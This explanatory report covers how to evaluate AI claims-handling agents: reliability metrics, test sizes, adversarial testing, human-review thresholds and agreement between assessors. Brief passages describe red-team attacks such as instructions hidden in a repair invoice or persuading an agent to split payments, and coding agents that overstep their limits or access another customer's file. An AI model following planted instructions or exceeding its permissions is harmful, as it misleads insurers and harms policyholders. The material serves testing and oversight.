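| | Discrimination | Whether successes have higher confidence than failures |
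| | Brier score | The squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations were |

An agent can be well calibrated but have poor discrimination, meaning that its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a claims handler decide which claims to check. An insurer that wants to review only the doubtful claims needs an agent with good discrimination.

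The paper's overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because a good average could hide a rare catastrophe. The separate safety score also needs careful interpretation. It equals 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity, so an agent that commits the worst kind of violation in 1% of tasks still scores 0.99.

The researchers tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on the 26 customer-service tasks and 165 general-assistant tasks, running each task five times. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the general tasks. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination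 on the general tasks did not, and in some of the newest models it got worse. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in customer service, which is a concern for anyone buying an agent that pays claims.

These results come from two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and a language model judged the violations. According to the paper, an earlier preprint misstated the outcome consistency calculation, so figures from different versions may not match.

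An evaluator can do most of this testing once for all deployers, because repeating runs and simulating tool failures requires little local knowledge. But how consistent the agent must be depends on how each deployer uses it. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant to a claims handler but unacceptable working alone.

### How many runs a test needs

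If an agent fails in a proportion p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If an agent has no failures in 30 runs, the upper bound on its failure rate is therefore about 10%. With no failures in 300 runs, the bound is about 1%. The table shows how this applies to agents with different true failure rates.

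| Runs, with no failures allowed | 95% upper bound after a pass | Chance that a 3% agent passes | Chance that a 1% agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 40% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5% | 37% |
| 149 | 2.0% | 1% | 22% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 5% |

A demonstration on 30 claims is very weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that fails on 3% of claims, too many to meet the insurers' requirement, still has a 40% chance of handling all 30 without a failure. If an insurer tests ten such agents this way, at least one will almost certainly pass, so the insurer should retest the agent it chooses on new claims.

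The insurer needs 149 clean runs to support its limit of 2 errors in 100. The earlier figure of 148 came from a method that began by treating all error rates as equally likely. But this test would also reject 78% of agents with a true error rate of 1%, which is half the limit. To reject fewer good agents, the insurer has to allow some errors and test more claims. With about 1,275 claims and a maximum of 17 errors, an agent with a 2% error rate passes about 5% of the time, and an agent with a 1% error rate passes about 90% of the time.

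If a handler needs ten minutes to check each decision, 149 claims take about 25 hours and 1,275 take more than 210. Ten insurers each checking 1,275 claims would spend over 2,100 hours in total. An insurer that only wants to exclude very poor agents can test on 200 claims and allow up to five errors. An agent that errs on 6% of claims would pass this test about 2% of the time, and one that errs on 1% would fail it about as often.

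All these figures assume that the runs are independent and representative. Running the agent ten times on each of 30 claims produces 300 runs, but if the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given claim, they provide only as much information as 30 runs. If the correlation between runs of the same claim is 0.5, the 300 runs provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, and if none fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 5%. *READY or Not* therefore keeps repeated runs of a case together in its statistics, and recommends the same for cases that share a customer or site. Using 300 different claims would raise a similar problem if they all came from one hailstorm.

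For the test to be representative, the claims must be a random sample of those the agent will handle, and the agent must be the version the insurer will use. Even then, a few hundred runs give little information about rare disasters. An agent that makes a ruinous payment on one in 1,000 claims has about a 74% chance of handling 300 claims without making one. A payment limit enforced by software protects against such payments better than a larger sample does.

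### Adversarial testing

Adversarial testers try to make the agent fail. They might hide instructions in a repair invoice, impersonate a policyholder or persuade the agent to split one large payment into several small ones. This shows which failures a determined person can cause, but not how often the agent mishandles ordinary claims. The run-count formula does not apply, because an attacker chooses the inputs and can repeat whatever works. The useful results are the weaknesses testers find and whether the developer's fixes withstand new attacks.

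This testing requires scarce specialists and a safe copy of the system. Huo and colleagues note that adversarial inputs are hard to construct systematically, and that the software used to build agents rarely lets testers simulate partial failures such as an unreachable service. If testers find no problems, it may therefore be only because they lacked skill, time or access.

A single evaluator can give a specialist team year-round work and test whether an attack that worked on one agent also works on others. It should keep some attacks secret, since developers can otherwise train their agents to resist the known ones without making them safer in general. Each insurer still needs to attack the tools and entry points it has added.

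### Interview-style questioning

An assessor can also question the agent as an employer would question a job applicant. This takes minutes and needs no test system, but it measures only what the agent says, and an agent that correctly explains the payment limit may still exceed it. El Filali and Bedar warn that people who compare answers may prefer long or assertive ones to accurate ones, and that a language model used as a judge has its own biases.

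Cao and colleagues compared interviews with other selection methods, but for choosing teams of models to work together, not agents for deployers. They selected four models at a time from pools of 10 and 32. Each team worked in four ways: sending each question to one member, revising a shared draft, merging the members into a single model, and ranking and combining their answers. The teams answered school mathematics problems, questions that invite common misconceptions, and short programming tasks.

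The study compares nine selection algorithms. One uses the models' descriptions, three use their observed behaviour, two combine descriptions with behaviour, and three use a language model as a recruiter. The baselines are random choice, the largest models and the models with the best individual scores.

In the interview method, a small language model asked each candidate four questions designed to expose errors, for example by including a false premise. The model rated all ten candidates in the smaller pool 9 or 9.5 out of 10, although their answers differed visibly in quality. Cao and colleagues corrected this by showing the model the transcripts side by side and telling it to differentiate between the candidates. An insurer that interviews several agents should do the same, because separate ratings may not distinguish them.

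The capability-profile method uses each model's scores on ten other benchmarks to pick the four models whose profiles differ most. The table shows simple averages of the published scores (out of 100) across all 12 combinations of task and way of working.

| Selection method | Pool of 10 | Pool of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Interview scores | 54.3 | 47.8 |
| Most varied capability profiles | 46.7 | 56.8 |
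| Best individual scorers | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Random teams | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| Single best model, without a team | 57.3 | 61.6 |

Interviews did better than the other two methods in the small pool, but worse than random choice in the large one. The poor result in the large pool came from mathematics, where teams chosen by interview averaged 35, against 83 for teams of the best individual scorers. The interview teams did better on the misconception questions (51 against 39) and about equally well on programming. The best individual scorers were chosen using practice questions from the same test, so testing agents directly on the task seems to have revealed a skill that the interviews missed.

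Cao and colleagues recommend selecting by observed capability as the safest default. The averages support this only weakly. One such method, which selects models with different patterns of right and wrong answers, scored 61.8 in the large pool, barely above the single best model. In the small pool, no method matched the single best model. Some teams did much better in particular combinations, so the choice of method depends heavily on how the models will work together.

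Interviews clearly succeeded only in keeping out models trained to misbehave, excluding more of them than any other method did. The interviewer and the models were all small, so the results may differ for leading models. For now, an evaluator or deployer can reasonably use an interview to find suspicious behaviour and ideas for further tests, but not to decide which agent to use.

### The supervised trial and READY

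In a supervised trial, the agent works on live cases and people check its decisions before they take effect. The trial tests the agent and its reviewers together, so the deployer has to run it. It is usually the most expensive method, because experienced staff check work they might otherwise have done themselves. It can also make the agent look better than it is if reviewers are more careful during the trial than they will be a year later, or if the trial ends before customers dispute the decisions.

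The deployer then has to decide how much checking to keep, and the READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) procedure is one method for doing so. *READY or Not* demonstrates it on audits of hospital records. For example, an agent might have to decide whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The agent answers yes, no, or one of two kinds of "cannot be determined", and states its confidence.

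The team first defines the workflow: the cases, the tools available to the agent and what counts as success. In the main analysis, an audit succeeded if its answer matched the reference answer.

Next, the team lists the oversight policies it would consider. In the study, each policy accepted the agent's answer if its confidence reached a certain threshold and otherwise sent the case to a clinician. The reliability of the agent and its reviewers together is

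R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the success rate in those cases, and h is the success rate in reviewed cases. The team needs to run the agent only once per case to compare all the thresholds, because the decision to review comes after the agent has finished.

The team then chooses the cheapest policy that meets its reliability target. If every review costs the same, this is the policy that sends the fewest cases to people. A threshold that only just meets the target on one set of cases may do so by luck, so the researchers required an extra margin of 5 percentage points.

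Finally, the team freezes the policy and tests it on held-out cases, which were not used to choose it. The policy qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target. If it fails, the team must collect new cases before testing a different threshold.

The researchers ran 16 agent systems on 750 cases, using half to choose the policies and half to check them. At a reliability target of 76%, 15 systems qualified. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, qualified only by sending every case to a person. Its confidence scores took only five different values, none of which worked as a threshold.

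Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.5% and 72.8%, so a benchmark would have ranked them as equals. But GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review to qualify (39.2% of cases, against 29.6% for Sonnet 5), because its confidence predicted its mistakes less reliably.

GLM-5.2 shows why the held-out check matters. Its policy sent only 10.9% of cases to people, and its estimated reliability was 76.2%, just above the target. The policy did not qualify because the lower bound on its reliability was 72.5%. Over a range of targets, 95% of policies qualified with the 5-point margin and only 46% without it.

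Comparing systems by the share of cases that need review at a single reliability target is rough, and comparing them across several targets is fairer. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate alone, and Qwen's confidence predicted its mistakes better than MiniMax's did. Yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on only 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold gave a reliability of 87.4%, far above the target.

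The greatest weakness is that no clinician reviewed any of the cases. The researchers assumed that people would resolve 90% of them correctly. They also calculated the accuracy reviewers would need for each policy to qualify, which was 68% for Sonnet 5 but 85% for MiniMax M3 and 89% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Reviewers might well do worse than 90%, since they would receive the cases the agent was least confident about. The assumption also capped every policy's reliability at 90%, and at a target of 85% every system had to send more than 90% of cases to people.

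The insurers' requirement is much stricter. Suppose the claims agent handles 80% of claims without review and gets 98% of them right. If handlers decide 99% of the remaining claims correctly, overall reliability is 98.2%, which meets the requirement. If they decide only 95% correctly, it falls to 97.4%, which is too low. Meeting the requirement therefore depends on the handlers' accuracy, so each insurer has to measure it.

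Proving that the requirement is met is harder still. With 375 held-out claims, as in the hospital study, an insurer could allow no more than two errors. An agent and handlers who together were right on 98.2% of claims would pass that check only about 3% of the time. To show reliably that accuracy was above 98%, the insurer would need thousands of claims or a more accurate combination of agent and handlers.

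READY could divide the work between a shared evaluator and the insurers, because it keeps the agent's results separate from each organisation's assumptions. The evaluator could run the agent on a common set of claims and give every insurer the results. Each insurer could then enter its own reliability target, review costs and measured handler accuracy, and work out its policy without running the agent again. This works only if the common claims resemble the insurer's own and if people review the agent's decisions after it has finished. If handlers correct the agent partway through a claim, they change what it does next, so the insurer has to test each policy by running the agent under it.

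## How far assessors agree and what training changes

Most ways of testing an agent rely on an assessor's judgment of its work. For example, a claims handler decides whether a refusal was right, or a language model scores a letter against a list of criteria. Competent assessors can disagree about the same work, so an insurer that relies on one verdict needs to know how likely another assessor is to agree with it.

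### Three kinds of disagreement

Suppose several teams score agents out of 100 and approve those that reach 80. One team may be stricter and score every agent five points lower than the others do. It will rank the agents in the same order but approve fewer of them. Teams may also weigh qualities differently. If one cares most about correct payments and another about clear letters, they will rank the agents differently even if they are equally strict on average. And a team's judgments may vary from day to day, as when a tired handler passes a letter on Friday that she would have failed on Monday.

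Common criteria, training and repetition affect these differences in different ways:

| Source of disagreement | Common criteria | Training | Repetition by the same team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness | Help if they fix what counts as a pass | Helps, especially practice on borderline cases | No effect |
| Weighing of qualities | Help if they fix the weights | Helps assessors read the criteria alike | No effect |
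| Variation between occasions | Help a little, by leaving less to mood | Helps a little, for the same reason | Helps most |

Repeated scoring by the same team soon brings little improvement. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points because teams differ in strictness, 4 because they weigh criteria differently and 5 from one occasion to the next. If these three sources of variation are independent, a single score has a standard deviation of about 7.1 points. A team that scores the agent four times and takes the average reduces this to 5.6, but it can never get below 5 because its strictness and priorities stay the same. Averaging the scores of different teams reduces all three sources of variation.

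Insurers can legitimately weigh some things differently. An insurer with many elderly customers, for example, may have good reason to care more about clear letters. The ten insurers can share a definition of a wrong decision and still set their own weights.

A verdict can also change because the agent behaved differently in the second test. To measure only the disagreement between assessors, the insurers should have them judge recordings of the same runs.

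### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two assessors reach the same verdict. This can look impressive when most agents pass, because two teams that each approve 90% of agents at random would still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each team passes agents. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

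Suppose two teams judge the same 100 agents:

| | Team B passes | Team B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Team A passes | 60 | 10 |
| Team A rejects | 10 | 20 |

The two teams agree on 80 of 100 agents, so observed agreement (Pₒ) is 0.80. Each team passes 70% and rejects 30%. By chance, both would pass an agent 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both would reject it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so chance agreement (Pₑ) is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. Researchers conventionally call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. Agreement here is moderate, and the verdict on one agent in five depends on which team assessed it.

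Kappa does not show whether the teams' disagreements run in one direction. If team A passed 20 agents that team B failed, and B passed none that A failed, agreement would still be 80% and kappa would be 0.55. That pattern would suggest that A is more lenient, and the teams might remove much of the disagreement by agreeing on a pass mark. Assessors should publish the table of verdicts alongside kappa so that readers can see the direction of disagreement.

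Kappa is also hard to interpret when failures are rare. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse microscope images, compared a judge model with an expert cell biologist. They agreed on 97% of the critical items, but kappa was only 0.52. The expert marked only 8 of the 221 items as failures, and the judge missed four of them, which matters more to a deployer than the agreement rate or kappa.

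Kappa can fall to zero or below when failures are rare. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which examines coding agents that overstep their limits, one judge model's kappa with human annotators was 0.85 for file reading but slightly negative on two other measures. The paper attributes the low values largely to the rarity of violations. Rarity can lower kappa, but the judge may still be poor, since a judge that never reported a violation would have high raw agreement and a kappa of zero. The disagreements were also concentrated in runs with very long logs, where the judges may have failed to track what the agent had used.

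For numerical scores or more than two assessors, researchers use related measures such as Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation. Each equals 1 when assessors agree perfectly and is near zero when they agree no better than chance.

### Experts and untrained raters

Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, asked experts and non-experts to rate 21 AI-written plans for a cancer research project. An agent with a package of research instructions wrote 12 of the plans, and models without the package wrote the other nine. Two experts rated every plan on seven-point scales. Two of four non-expert reviewers, who had a general biomedical background, also rated each plan.

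The experts barely agreed on which plans were better. The intraclass correlation for their overall ratings was −0.15, although their scores differed by only 0.67 points on average. Most plans received similar scores, so small differences of opinion were enough to change their ranking. The experts rated the agent's plans 0.39 points higher on average, which is less than the experts typically differed from each other. Non-experts agreed only slightly more about quality, with a correlation of 0.11.

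Experts and non-experts sometimes valued different things. For the model Kimi K2.6, non-experts rated the agent's plans 1.68 points higher than the plain model's, while experts saw no difference. Yao and colleagues suggest that the package made the plans more readable without fixing their methods. That comparison rests on three plans, and the researchers work for the company that supplied the package, so it is only weak evidence of what untrained assessors might miss.

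Larger comparisons of trained and untrained raters concern conversations. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that in 48% of conversations where experts judged the reply to a troubled speaker dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the speaker's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. The figure overstates how far a typical crowdworker was from the experts, because one dissenting crowdworker was enough for a conversation to count. Still, untrained raters can mistake a fault for a strength, and a claims agent's polite but wrong refusal might fool them in the same way.

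Untrained raters also differ widely from one another. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 chatbot responses, and each response received about five ratings. Agreement between one worker and the average of the others was weak (alpha 0.32). The model o3 agreed more closely with the workers' average (0.58). The study does not treat the workers' ratings as correct answers, so o3's higher figure shows only that it was closer to their consensus.

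Even experts may disagree when they have little to observe. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI specialists estimated how far current AI could automate work tasks. At least two rated each task, and the researchers arranged extra reviews to keep the ratings close. Alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was still only 0.54. An insurer that asks consultants whether "agents can do claims" should expect answers to vary at least this much. A trial on recorded claims would give the consultants something more definite to judge.

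### People and language-model judges

Experts can agree well when they judge recorded runs against clear criteria. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two professionals labelled 198 outputs of phone-operating agents as safe actions, unsafe actions or plain failures. The 95% confidence interval for their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.69 to 0.85.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gives the most useful comparison of people with judge models. Three experts independently passed or failed 100 runs by agents that use tools and read images. Any two of them agreed on about 89% of runs, with an average kappa of 0.78. The researchers used the experts' majority verdicts (44 passes and 56 fails) as the reference for assessing four judge models.

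| Judge model | Agreement | Kappa | Runs passed that experts failed | Runs failed that experts passed | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 0.71 | 2 | 12 | 34 |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 87% | 0.74 | 10 | 3 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 0.68 | 9 | 7 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.58 | 2 | 18 | 28 |

Claude and Qwen had almost the same kappa but made opposite mistakes. Claude rarely passed a run that the experts had failed, but it failed 12 that they had passed. An insurer mainly worried about wrongful payments might prefer Claude as a judge, and one that has already rejected several usable agents might prefer Qwen. The researchers chose Claude because they wanted few wrongful passes.

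Differences in strictness matter less for choosing between agents than for approving one. Three of the judges scored the same ten agents on 258 tasks and ranked them almost identically. But Claude Opus 4.5, which all three ranked first, succeeded on 49% of tasks according to the strictest judge and 59% according to the most lenient. If the insurers set a minimum success rate of 55%, its approval would depend on which judge scored it.

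The Qwen judge also seemed to favour Qwen agents. It scored them 6.8 points higher than the Gemini judge did, but scored other agents only 1.3 points higher. The Claude judge showed no such preference. Scores varied little between occasions by comparison. When one judge scored the same recordings three times, the overall success rate moved by less than two points. Individual verdicts may have changed more, because opposite changes cancel out in the overall rate.

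Agreement rates depend on which agents are in the sample. *RideWay* (2026) compared human labels with the verdicts of a panel of judge models on 75 runs by tool-using agents. The two agreed on all 30 runs by models in the paper's first two tiers, but on only 38 of the 45 runs by models in the other two. An insurer should therefore check its judge on runs from the agents it is considering.

Assessors seem to agree more easily on narrow questions. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) splits each task into subgoals and gives the judge grading notes for each. The judge's kappa with a human rater was between 0.84 and 0.92, but these figures are higher because the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement. If those cases were left out, the insurers would not learn how the judge handles the decisions most likely to cause disputes.

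*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) used six broader criteria for an agent's goals, plans and actions. Three people graded 117 recorded runs. Average alpha between people and judges was 0.73 on the development set and 0.67 on the test set. The people also agreed with each other slightly less on the test set, so those runs may have been harder to judge.

Some studies make a potentially unfair comparison when they report that a judge model agrees with people better than people agree with each other. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts looked for failures in transcripts of language models working together. On spotting invented facts, the experts' kappa among themselves was 0.40, but the judge's kappa with their majority verdict was 0.71. The majority verdict averages out differences between the experts' personal thresholds, so it is easier to agree with than a single expert. To test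 whether the judge can replace one expert, researchers should also compare each expert with the majority of the others.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) made a fairer comparison by measuring how well individual raters agreed with one another and with the judge, though it used chatbot responses rather than agents' work. Kappa was 0.76 between pairs of people, over 90 comparisons, and 0.71 between a person and the judge, over 180. On that task, the judge agreed with a person about as well as another person did.

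### One judge model against another

Judge models can agree closely on one quality and hardly at all on another. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) had three models score 200 runs by agents travelling through a simulated New York, where other agents might mislead them. Kappa between pairs of judges was 0.62 to 0.76 on whether an agent headed efficiently for its destination, but only 0.13 to 0.30 on whether it was susceptible to manipulation. The judges could not easily tell a harmless detour from a successful deception from a log alone.

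In the claims agent's security tests, the log may look like routine work even if a fraudster has persuaded the agent to accept a false repair invoice. A judge that is reliable on payment amounts may be close to useless at recognising such persuasion, so the insurers would need separate agreement figures for payment amounts and persuasion.

Judges also disagree about why agents fail. In *BenchTrace* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each located and classified the main failures in agents' runs on six tasks. Their kappa on failure type, calculated only for failures that both models found in roughly the same steps, ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 across the tasks. Human experts then settled the conflicts. If an evaluator sends automated diagnoses to the developer without human review, the developer could repair the wrong part of the agent.

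### The same evidence or different evidence

In all these comparisons, the assessors saw the same runs. Separate teams usually gather their own evidence, which can reduce agreement much further. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference for judge models. It proposes a scale from 0 to 7 "stripes" for how well a released agent is engineered. Panels of three judges rate 40 capabilities, such as whether something stops the agent from running forever, and fixed rules turn the ratings into a level.

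The researchers tried the scale on 30 public agents, using only the agents' code and documentation. When a second panel judged the same selection of files, it gave the same level in 27 of the 30 cases, with a kappa of 0.79. For 22 of the agents, the researchers also compared panels that had mostly seen different selections of files. The levels matched in only 11 of the 22 cases, and kappa fell to 0.09.

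The individual ratings still agreed well when the files changed, with an alpha of 0.81, but that figure covers only capabilities that both panels rated. If one panel hadn't seen the file that limits the agent's running time, it left that capability unrated, and the missing rating could lower the level. A team could therefore report high agreement on its ratings even if agreement on its final verdicts was little better than chance.

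Two safety ratings were unreliable even within a panel. Alpha was 0.37 for whether the agent keeps untrusted text separate from its instructions, and 0.22 for whether it reports its own failures. The better results also need caution, for two reasons. Almost every answer came from one version of Claude, so agreement between panels largely reflected the consistency of a single model. The researchers had also revised the scoring rules after seeing results for these agents.

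Naik and colleagues have proposed a validation study but have not run it. It would use new agents and fix the rules before anyone assessed those agents. Assessors independent of the scale's developers would include at least two human experts per agent and judge models from at least two providers. The human experts would not see the models' ratings. Repeated assessments with different evidence would measure how reliable the levels are.

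The study would also test validity. Other people, who did not know the levels, would measure how each agent coped with broken tools and network faults and how often it broke rules under attack. The hypotheses are that agents with higher scores fail less often under such faults, and that agents held at a lower level for not meeting the safety requirements commit more violations than agents with similar scores that meet them. Until someone runs the study, there is no evidence that an agent with more stripes is safer to deploy.

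### Evidence from hiring

Employers have studied disagreement between assessors for much longer. *Employment Interview Reliability* (Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch, 2013) combined 125 estimates of agreement between job interviewers, with a total sample of 32,428. Average reliability was 0.74 when interviewers sat on the same panel but 0.44 when they interviewed the candidate separately.

Panel members hear the same answers on the same day, but separate interviewers may get different answers from the same person, so their ratings may also differ because the answers did. *AgentStripes* similarly found good agreement on shared evidence and poor agreement on different evidence. If the insurers' teams all score one set of recordings, their agreement will probably overstate how often ten separate assessments would reach the same verdict.

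In structured interviews, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers share a method for scoring the answers. Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012) note that earlier reviews consistently found that structured interviews predicted job performance better than unstructured ones. Structure doesn't remove disagreement, though, and Huffcutt and colleagues found that highly structured interviews were less reliable than expected when different interviewers held them separately.

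*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimated how well selection methods predict job performance. The correlation was 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Squaring these correlations shows that structured interviews account for about 18% of the variation in performance and unstructured ones for about 4%. The estimates are lower than older ones, which overcorrected for the fact that employers see only the performance of people they hired.

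Rater training aims to give assessors a common standard. In frame-of-reference training, they learn what each quality means, study examples of good and bad performance, practise rating, and compare their ratings with experts' ratings. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater Training Revisited*, combined studies of this training and found that it improved rating accuracy by about half a standard deviation on average. If accuracy were normally distributed among raters, an average trained rater would be more accurate than about 69% of untrained ones. "Accuracy" mostly means closeness to the experts' scores, so trainees would also learn any mistakes the experts made.

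Assessors can still disagree a good deal after training. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) had experts score people's conflict resolution and project management in recorded conversations. After several rounds of calibration, kappa between the experts was 0.45 to 0.64. The study reports no kappa from before calibration, so it doesn't show how much the training helped.

Assessors may also agree less when their ratings have consequences. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* reports an average reliability of 0.61 for overall ratings that supervisors gave for research, but 0.45 for ratings used in decisions about staff. If the same happens with agents, a practice exercise will overstate how well an insurer's assessors agree when a manager is waiting to launch.

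These hiring figures may not carry over to AI agents. Interviewers usually have long experience of how people's answers relate to their work, and that experience may mislead them about an agent. A developer can also replace the model inside an agent overnight, and nothing comparable happens to a new employee. In other ways, agents are easier to assess. An insurer can give an agent the same claim 50 times, keep a full record and compare each result with the correct payment, whereas hiring studies often have to rely on a supervisor's opinion. The hiring research supports shared criteria and rater training as sensible precautions, but an insurer can't use the hiring figures to predict how closely its own assessors will agree.

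### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose an agent mishandles six claims in a test of 100. In four it pays the wrong amount, and in two it pays correctly after opening another customer's file. Two handlers trained from the same manual check only the payments, because the manual covers nothing else. Both report the same four errors, so their kappa is 1, and both underestimate the error rate by a third. More training from that manual would not help, because the handlers already apply it perfectly.

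According to the review *Best practices for interviewing applicants for medical school admissions*, applicants' grades and test scores influenced interviewers' ratings in unstructured interviews. Hiding the grades and scores reduced this bias but barely changed reliability, which went from 0.50 to 0.47, so measuring reliability alone would not have revealed the improvement. Knowing an agent's public benchmark rank could sway an assessor in the same way, so it makes sense to hide the rank and the developer's name until scoring is finished.

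Assessors can also overlook the same problems even when they don't use the same manual. Kalkar and colleagues describe a concern that many current evaluators move in the same professional circles as staff at leading AI developers and think alike about which risks matter. Ten teams recruited from those circles could agree closely and still miss the same problems. Using several judge models from one provider carries a similar risk.

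To detect shared mistakes, assessors need a reference independent of their own opinions. For claims, this might be the outcome of an appeal, a full reinvestigation of a random sample, or planted errors. Each has gaps. For example, most customers never appeal, and planted errors cover only the problems somebody thought of. An expert panel's verdict is easier to obtain, but the panel may have been trained on the same mistaken standard.

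### Proficiency tests and qualifications

In a proficiency test, assessors work through cases whose correct answers the organiser knows. Forensic laboratories use such tests to check their analysts, and Kalkar and colleagues propose them for AI evaluators. The evaluators would have to design evaluations, apply methods, interpret results and recognise when the evidence does not support a conclusion. Where possible, organisers would include test cases in routine work without telling the evaluators, because people may be more careful when they know someone is checking them.

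The proposal also includes a professional certificate, with specialised versions for particular sectors or regions. Evaluators would have to renew it periodically, as one existing privacy qualification requires every two years. An independent accreditor would check the certifying body, and an evaluation organisation could keep its official status only if its staff held current certificates. Neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet.

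A certificate would show that someone can apply a method, but not that the method supports the conclusions drawn from it. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want separate studies of what each method can measure and under what conditions. They point to forensic science, where reviewers have examined the evidence behind whole techniques as well as the skill of individual analysts. The proposal would also require evaluators to disclose when no reliable method exists for a question.

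The insurers could test their assessors without waiting for a national scheme. They could assemble 100 recorded claims, plant serious errors in 30 of them, and give the set to every assessor, including any judge model. They should report missed errors and false alarms separately, because an assessor who flagged every claim would catch all 30. They could repeat the test whenever the judge model changes.

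A test of this size would identify poor assessors but would not rank good ones. An assessor who caught 27 of the 30 errors would have an observed detection rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 73% to 98%. The insurers should also have people outside the assessment teams choose some of the planted errors. If the teams wrote the whole test, they would probably leave out the kinds of error they overlook in their work.

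## How assessors' errors change what is deployed

A shared evaluator's mistakes affect all ten insurers, and a simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a claims agent either meets the requirement of no more than 2 wrong decisions in 100 at all ten insurers (safe) or misses it at all ten (unsafe). Every assessor passes an unsafe agent with probability 0.10 (a false acceptance) and rejects a safe one with probability 0.20 (a false rejection). Each insurer deploys whatever its assessor passes.

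These error rates are assumptions. As of October 2026, there appears to be no direct comparison of the two arrangements to check the model against. The results below come from probability theory and from three theoretical works about other kinds of decisions.

### The same error rates under both arrangements

A single evaluator has a 10% chance of passing an unsafe agent, and all ten insurers then deploy it. If ten teams judge independently, each insurer has its own 10% chance of deploying it. The average is one deployment either way, but the spread is very different. The chance that at least one of n independent teams passes an unsafe agent is

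1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

where a is each team's false acceptance rate. For ten teams at 0.10, this is 65%.

| Outcome | Single evaluator | Ten independent teams |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe agent: average number of insurers deploying it | 1 | 1 |
| At least one insurer deploys it | 10% | 65% |
| At least three deploy it | 10% | 7% |
| All ten deploy it | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Safe agent: average number of insurers deploying it | 8 | 8 |
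| All ten deploy it | 80% | 11% |
| None deploys it | 20% | 1 in 10 million |

False rejections follow the same pattern. With separate teams, at least one insurer rejects a safe agent 89% of the time, but six or more insurers deploy it 97% of the time. With a single evaluator, one in five safe agents is not deployed by any insurer.

Both arrangements also deploy the same share of unsafe agents. If half the agents on offer are unsafe, one deployment in nine involves an unsafe agent. If four in five are unsafe, one deployment in three does, even though the assessors are no worse at telling safe agents from unsafe ones.

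The single evaluator has a 10% chance of approving each unsafe agent it assesses. If developers offered ten unsafe agents over several years, the evaluator would have a 65% chance of approving at least one of them for all ten insurers.

Separate teams look worse if they are less skilled. If untrained teams each pass an unsafe agent with probability 0.25, the chance that at least one insurer deploys it rises to 94%, and the average number of deployments rises to 2.5. Each team would need a false acceptance rate of about 1% to bring the chance of any deployment down to the single evaluator's 10%.

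If scores are normally distributed, with the same spread for safe and unsafe agents, a team could cut its false acceptance rate from 10% to 1% by raising its pass mark, but its false rejection rate would rise from 20% to about 57%. On average, about four insurers would then use a safe agent, instead of eight. To reach 1% and keep false rejections at 20%, each team would need about 2.2 times as many test claims, assuming that random variation in which claims are chosen is the only source of error.

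In the model, an agent is also either safe everywhere or safe nowhere. Suppose it is unsafe at three insurers and safe at the other seven. An evaluator that had to give one verdict for all ten would be wrong for at least three, even if it knew where the agent was unsafe. Ten separate teams with the error rates above would make 1.7 wrong decisions on average. If the agent were unsafe at only one insurer, the evaluator would do better, making one wrong decision while the teams averaged 1.9. An evaluator that can attach conditions to its approval avoids much of this problem.

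### How the harm adds up

Which arrangement is better depends on how the harm grows with the number of insurers that deploy an unsafe agent.

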